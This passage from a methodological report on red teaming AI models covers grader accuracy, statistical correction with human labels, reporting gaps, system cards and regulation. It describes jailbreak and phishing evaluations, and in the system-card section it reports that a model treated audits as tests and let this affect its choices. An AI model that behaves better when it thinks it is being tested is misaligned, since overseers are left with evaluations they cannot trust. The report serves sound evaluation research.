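The 2026 version reports similar effectiveness to human prompts on three datasets and, on average, about 20 times the geographic and demographic coverage. Quaye and colleagues argue for amplifying human testers instead of replacing them. In their earlier paper, they acknowledge that the expansion depends on the breadth of the original prompts and that the language models may fall back on stereotypes about cultures they know poorly.

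Combining human and machine ideas also helped in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025). Its success rate was 75% with only human-devised methods, 78% with only machine-devised ones, and 82% or 86% with both (the paper gives two figures). In the data from Mulla and colleagues, however, users solved fewer puzzles when they combined automation with manual work (63.1%) than when they used automation alone (76.9%). Some of the users who combined the two had probably turned to automation only after getting stuck.

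### Checking a grader against human labels

To check an automated grader, a team usually has people label some outputs, runs the grader on the same outputs and reports how often the two agree. This method counts every disagreement as the grader's mistake. Suppose the human labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect grader would then agree with them on 90% of outputs, while a grader that made exactly the same mistakes as the people would agree on 100%.

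The check is even less informative when the human labels are less reliable. The psychiatrists in Jafari's study had a single-rater reliability of at most 0.295, so even a perfect grader's scores would correlate with one psychiatrist's scores at only about √0.295, or 0.54. If crowdworkers got their labels by pasting the outputs into a chatbot, a grader's agreement with those labels may mean only that two models agree.

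In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared models with people without assuming that the human labels were correct. They took 14 classification tasks from published political science, such as deciding whether a text discusses taxes or attacks an opponent. The three, all doctoral students, labelled 100 texts per task without discussing them, and 13 models applied the same written rules.

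On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average Krippendorff's alpha among the three people was 0.61. Agreement between models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding one old, weak model. On the other seven tasks, alpha averaged 0.28 among people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between models and people. People and models also had trouble with the same texts. On the clearer tasks, models matched a person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, but only 66% when they didn't.

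The study also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who each labelled 20 texts and agreed with the three students much less than the models did. Half of those texts were the ones on which the models had disagreed most, so the crowdworkers' task was unusually hard. Even so, the result weakens the case for judging models by their agreement with untrained crowdworkers.

Several features of the study limit what it shows about safety. Political texts aren't written to fool a grader, whereas the output of an attacked model may be. The students had no training or practice session, so a trained team would probably agree more. The researchers used GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, to help draft the rules, so the rules may have suited models better than people.

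The most useful result for a red team may be that clearer rules improved agreement. When the researchers rewrote one task's instructions with better definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with the people, though agreement fell for two small models. A team should therefore check whether its success criterion covers the outputs that divide both the human raters and the models before it pays for more raters or a better model.

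### When the wording changes the labels

How a team words its request to a grader can matter as much as which model it chooses. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 versions of the same request and had two models sort 500 questions with each version by the kind of answer needed, such as a person or a number. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%. On a second task, judging the truth of political statements, the labels changed much less with the wording.

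These are small models from 2024, and the prompts Liu quotes name the six categories without defining them. Nakamura and colleagues found that careful phrasing added little once the rules were explicit, and that for most models, small changes in wording mattered more on texts that people disagreed about. The two studies are compatible, because a vague rule leaves more to the model and so gives the wording more influence.

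Liu suggests taking the majority label across ten prompts, which reduced the variation by about 90%. A second team would probably see a smaller reduction because it would write its own prompts, whereas two sets of ten drawn at random from the same 20 prompts share five on average.

### Graders under attack

Outputs from red teaming can be much harder to grade than ordinary ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety graders on outputs from four models under five kinds of attack, using 6,642 human labels. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would score 50%, the graders' average accuracy was below 60%. One grader's scores were barely related to the human labels. Given a harmful and a harmless output from the same model, it scored the harmful one higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

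The experiment was harder than ordinary grading because people labelled only outputs already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. The flagging was done by a separate grader, not one of the four being tested. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs in an ordinary test are plain refusals, and a grader gets all of them right but only 57% of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is 95.7%, and a developer could publish that figure without noticing how poorly the grader did on the harder outputs. The four graders tested were small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

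The paper's finding about repeated attempts applies to any imperfect grader. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and an attack counts as successful if the grader flags at least one of 100 replies. The attack would count as successful on 63% of goals against a model that never produces anything harmful, if the errors were independent. In one comparison, an attack that relied on many attempts had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

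An automated attacker makes this worse if it trains on the grader's verdicts, because it can learn to elicit harmless replies that the grader flags. The risk is smaller when a program can check the outcome directly, for example by recording whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address.

Using several graders doesn't solve the problem either, because on some goals the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Restricting the test to the 41 easiest of the 100 goals raised average accuracy to 70%, but a benchmark limited to such goals could leave out subtle harms such as propaganda.

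### The same wrong answer every time

A grader can give repeatable labels and still be wrong. Liu set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in their replies. A team that chose the worst prompt could have run it again, obtained nearly the same labels and reported excellent repeatability, even though the accuracy was 54.6%.

To keep a grader repeatable, a team needs to save the model's files, the exact prompt and the settings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out that this is possible with open-weight models but not with hosted ones, which providers often update or withdraw without notice. It also reports that providers frequently suspended the researchers' accounts for sending harmful material to hosted models for grading, which could interrupt an evaluation.

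A team that must use a hosted grader can keep 200 labelled outputs and rerun the grader on them before each evaluation. If an update has changed 1% of the grader's verdicts, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 will differ. Identical verdicts on all 200 are good evidence that the grader hasn't changed much, but they don't show that its verdicts are right.

### Correcting a large automated sample with a small human one

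A team can combine the scale of an automated grader with human judgement by having people check a random sample. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, describe methods of this kind, including one called prediction-powered inference. For a simple rate, the calculation is

corrected rate = grader's rate on all outputs + average of (human label − grader's label) in the sample,

where 1 means unsafe and 0 means safe.

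Suppose a grader flags 12% of 10,000 outputs as unsafe. People check a random sample of 500 from the full 10,000 and find that the grader overcounts by 4 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 12% − 4% = 8%, or about 800 unsafe outputs instead of 1,200.

The uncertainty depends on how many outputs people check and how often they disagree with the grader. An overcount of 4 points means 20 more false alarms than misses among the 500, but the sample could contain 20 false alarms and no misses, or 45 and 25. If *f* is the share of false alarms and *m* the share of misses, the standard error is

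√[(f + m − (f − m)²) / 500].

With 25 false alarms and 5 misses, the standard error is 1.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from 5.9% to 10.1%. With 45 false alarms and 25 misses, the estimate is still 8%, but the margin of error grows from 2.1 to 3.3 points.

If the team had ignored the grader and used only the 500 human labels, the margin would have been 2.4 points. In the first case, adding the 10,000 automated verdicts reduces the margin only to 2.1 points, and in the second it makes the estimate less precise. Wang and Li found a similar problem in practice with comments that might be hate speech. Correcting the models' single best labels in this way gave larger errors with all three models than using 300 human labels alone.

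The team can get more from the same labels by analysing flagged and unflagged outputs separately. Suppose the grader flagged 60 of the 500, and people confirmed 35 of these. They also found 5 unsafe outputs among the other 440. The estimate is then

0.12 × 35/60 + 0.88 × 5/440 = 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.08.

The result is again 8%, but the margin is smaller.

| Use of 500 human labels | 95% margin of error |
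|---|---|
| Ignore the grader | 2.4 points |
| Subtract the average overcount | 2.1 points |
| Analyse flagged and unflagged outputs separately | 1.7 points |
| The same, but check 194 flagged and 306 unflagged outputs | 1.3 points |

Checking more of the flagged outputs helps because people are least certain to agree with the grader on those. The team then has to weight the flagged and unflagged groups by their shares of all 10,000 outputs, as in the formula, or it will greatly overestimate the unsafe rate.

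It also helps to keep the grader's stated probability of harm instead of reducing it to yes or no. In Wang and Li's experiments, using probabilities with the simple correction reduced errors by 3% to 21% across three models and three datasets.

The saving depends mainly on the price of a human label. At the $5 assumed earlier for a two-minute expert rating, 500 labels cost $2,500. If the model grader costs $100 to grade 10,000 outputs, the total is $2,600 for a margin of 1.7 points. Experts working alone would have to rate about 940 outputs to reach the same margin, which would cost $4,700. With crowdworkers at 67 cents per label, the total is about $435 with the grader and $630 without it, a saving of less than $200.

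In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the accuracy of model graders varied with the model being tested and the type of attack. A team comparing two systems therefore needs humans to check a random sample from each.

The correction can't remove mistakes that the human labelers share with the grader. Some outputs may also have no correct label under the written rule, and Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range to account for them. If 650 of the 10,000 outputs are clearly unsafe and another 300 could reasonably be labeled either safe or unsafe, the unsafe rate is between 6.5% and 9.5%, and collecting more labels won't narrow that range.

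### Work that still needs people

People still have to decide what counts as harm and write the rule, but models can help them find weak points in it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models on a sample and having people review the texts on which the models disagree. A safety team should also have people review a random selection of outputs on which the models agree, since the four safety graders sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

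The labels used to correct a grader also have to come from people who can recognise the harm, which for psychiatric advice usually means experts.

The evidence for replacing human attackers is strongest for tasks with a predefined goal. GPT-Red worked on fixed scenarios, the bounty that Anthropic compared with Anvil had eight set questions, and each of Dreadnode's puzzles had a hidden answer to find. None of these comparisons tested whether an automated attacker would notice a kind of harm that nobody had listed. People did notice such harms in Anthropic's 2022 exercise, when their attacks included subjects the researchers hadn't expected.

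NIST, the US standards agency, regards human red-teaming competitions as a key way to test defences because real attackers keep changing their methods. OpenAI plans to continue human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red. It makes sense for a developer that tests every release to use automated attackers for the known goals each time and pay people to look for new ones.

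## Recording and reporting an evaluation so that others can repeat it

Researchers who publish human evaluations usually leave out details that a second team would need. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (June 2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed papers from the main computational linguistics conferences in which people assessed long passages of machine-written text. They coded 284 papers by hand on 20 reporting criteria, and 26 of those papers were about safety and jailbreaking.

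| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines given to raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard error or confidence interval | 10% |
| Sample size planned with a power analysis | 0% |

The median paper met 7 of the 20 criteria, and none met them all, even though any mention of a detail counted. Some gaps are harmless, since a paper whose authors did the rating themselves, for example, has no recruitment platform to report. Mei and colleagues expected most studies to meet 15 or 16 criteria.

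The review also shows how easily such details go wrong. Its methods section gives the coders' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81%, with a kappa of 0.51, but its sample paragraph for other researchers to copy gives 73% and 0.54. One table lists standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points, which seem too small by a factor of √500, the square root of the number of times the researchers resampled their data. With 284 papers, the margin of error on the 52% figure for guidelines is about six percentage points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

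Mei and colleagues then used a language model to extend the analysis to about 1,800 more papers. They compared its answers with human ones on 125 papers and used only the questions it answered correctly more than 75% of the time. Pay (78%), agreement (78%) and power analysis (100%) met this threshold, but recruitment platform (71%) and guidelines (50%) did not, so the rates for those two come from the hand-coded papers alone.

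This threshold is too easy to meet for details that papers rarely report. Only about 6% of the hand-coded papers mentioned filtering out poor ratings, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 94% of the time. The model passed despite being right only 90% of the time. About a fifth of the papers that the automatic filters selected for hand coding also did not belong in the review. The larger analysis is therefore best read as weak evidence that reporting changed little between 2023 and 2025.

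### What the existing forms omit

The Human Evaluation Datasheet is a form for recording how researchers ran a human evaluation. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) describes the original version, which covers how many outputs people rated, how the researchers chose those outputs, and how they recruited and trained the raters. Belz and Thomson used the form in repeat studies and then revised it in *HEDS 3.0* (2024) so that different people would fill it in more consistently.

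Shimorina and Belz (2022) acknowledge that completing the form takes substantial effort. However, *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that a team can answer most of the questions before the study starts. The team can then use the form as its plan and later record only what changed.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short summary of all of a model's evaluations. It lists the languages tested, the benchmark, metric and prompting method behind each score, and any outside risk assessments. They filled it in for three models. For OLMo 2, the only safety result they found was an average of 80.6 across six datasets. With that average, the model could have scored 50 on one dataset and about 87 on each of the other five. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they found a blog post that mentioned a safety review but gave neither its findings nor any detailed red teaming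 procedures.

Neither form suits red teaming. The original datasheet has questions about a system's input, output, task and languages, but not its version or safeguards, and none of its five parts covers attackers. EvalCards has a row for safety scores but no fields for how long attackers spent or how many attempts they made. The table lists what a red team should add, using Team A's phishing evaluation as an example.

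| Detail | What Team A might write |
|---|---|
| Attacker hours | 20 crowdworkers, one hour each, measured from logs without breaks |
| Attempts per goal | 40 kinds of phishing email, five conversations each, one reply per turn |
| Failed attempts | 170 conversations, all kept, plus three lost to server errors |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 200 complete conversations, whatever the result |
| Model version | Version identifier, test dates, temperature and standing instructions |
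| Safeguards | Input filter on, no switching to another model, no account bans |

The stopping rule can change the rate considerably. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a team stops at its first success and divides one by the number of attempts. Some teams will succeed on the first try and report 100%. The average reported rate is

0.05 × ln(1/0.05) / 0.95 = 0.158, or 15.8%,

more than three times the true rate. Failed attempts matter just as much, because eight published jailbreaks could come from 50 attempts or 5,000.

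Even specialists in evaluation give little attention to reporting. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers about evaluation methods and found that only 24 dealt with reporting. They warn that a score alone can hide failures on individual examples and the choices behind the scoring.

### Two system cards as records

System cards are often the main public record of a developer's red teaming. Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra two days later.

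The Anthropic card records attempts well because it counts successes both per attempt and per scenario. For example, a reader can calculate that the browser test's 10 broken scenarios out of 110 are compatible with a true rate between 5% and 16%. To run the test again, an outsider would need the scenarios, the text of the attacks and the safeguards as they stood in September.

The safeguards on a tested system may be the hardest part of it to recover. Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards, so the model's version alone doesn't identify the system. The safeguards can also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% within two months of its release.

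Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's safeguards passed some queries to Opus 4.8, so an outsider testing Fable 5 may not reach it. A red team therefore needs to log which model answered each message. Anthropic ran its agent tests of Claude Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so a customer who repeated them on the ordinary product would be testing a better-protected system.

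OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates fixed jailbreak tests from multi-turn conversations. In a related post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since it would be about four standard errors even with only 50 requests per model. But if the set includes jailbreaks that testers developed by attacking Sol, the comparison is biased in Astra's favour.

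An outsider could attack Astra with new prompts but couldn't repeat OpenAI's whole programme, because OpenAI drew some of its difficult requests from real users' conversations and its newest automated attackers are internal.

The result could also depend on the tester's account. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more when it flags a user as potentially high risk. A red teamer who sends repeated jailbreaks might well be flagged, and would then be testing a stricter system than most people use.

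Outsiders can't reproduce some of the measures in system cards. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. This figure relies on readings of the model's internal activity, which customers can't obtain. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that the card leaves both the meaning of the figure and the size of the effect unclear. The finding also matters for human red teaming, because a model that recognises a red teamer's odd request as a test may behave better than it would with a real criminal.

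System cards also change after publication, so a second team should note which version it used. Two days after releasing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected the name "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and fixed the effort setting given for one result. Both companies publish change logs where readers can find such corrections.

Evaluators have little time to repeat an evaluation before a newer model comes out. Fable 5.1 had a successor after ten weeks, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out eleven weeks after the Astra card.

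### Dangerous content, privacy and contracts

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. Publishing a transcript that contains working malware would let other researchers check the rating, but it would also give the malware to criminals. Evaluators can publish the success criterion, the counts and the harmless transcripts, and let vetted researchers read the rest on a secure computer. Having experts give two new ratings to each of 200 conversations would cost about $2,000 at the $5 per rating assumed earlier, so access to the transcripts is probably a bigger obstacle than money.

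Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can already apply for controlled access to Mythos 5.2, and a developer could run a similar scheme for evaluation records. The team should also publish a cryptographic hash of the full file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, so that later reviewers can confirm they received the original. If the team removes text from a public report, it should mark the gap and give the reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions.

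A dataset must link each rater's answers so that others can calculate how much the result depends on a few strict raters, but this conflicts with the raters' privacy. Removing names may not be enough to protect them. The 104 raters in DICES-350 included only nine White men and nine Asian women. If a dataset divided 104 people by five ethnic groups, two genders and three age bands, the average group would have 3.5 members. Somebody who remembered a colleague's answers to a dozen disputed conversations could probably identify that colleague in the dataset and see all their other answers.

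A workable compromise is to give each rater a new random identifier in every dataset and store the key separately. The public file can use broad demographic categories and merge very small groups, while approved researchers get more detailed ones. If this is still too risky, the team can publish the variances between items, between raters and within raters, which let readers calculate margins of error without seeing anyone's answers. The team should tell raters about these plans before they agree to take part.

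Confidentiality agreements can bias the public record if they let a developer choose which results appear. Suppose a developer hires five outside companies, and each has a 30% chance of finding nothing. The chance that at least one finds nothing is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so the developer will usually have a clean report to publish. To prevent this, the contract can guarantee that every company's hours, attempts, model version and overall result are published. The developer could still withhold the technical details of any flaw until it has fixed it.

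Independent testers can lose their accounts under terms of service that forbid attempts to get around safeguards, as happened to the researchers who sent harmful material to hosted graders. Developers could offer registered research accounts and promise not to ban or sue people who follow agreed rules. These accounts would need the same safeguards as ordinary ones. Outsiders also need a way to dispute published results. EvalCards recommends a public form, a named team to respond, and deadlines for its decisions.

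### What the rules require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, evaluations should have internal validity (the result is sound under the test conditions), external validity (it also applies outside them) and reproducibility.

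The Code does not set a minimum number of attackers or raters. Developers send their full reports to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. A developer could therefore satisfy the regulator without giving outside researchers enough information to repeat the tests.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to state how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. These descriptions help readers see what is missing, but a summary still doesn't give another team enough detail to repeat the evaluation.

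### How to judge a published result

The success criterion and the number of tries matter most when a developer compares two rates. Attackers' skill and hours matter most when it reports that nobody broke the system. For any human red teaming result, a reader can ask:

- What counted as a success, and are there examples of borderline cases?
- Who attacked, for how many hours, and what did their pay reward?
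- How many tries did each goal get? Does the rate count tries or goals?
- How many attempts failed, and did the team decide in advance when to stop?
- Which model version and safeguards did the attackers face, and on what dates?
- How many different people rated the outputs, could they recognise the harm, and how often did they agree on the "unsafe" label?
- Does the margin of error allow for a few people having done most of the attacking or rating?
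- Can another team get the transcripts and individual ratings, at least under controlled access?
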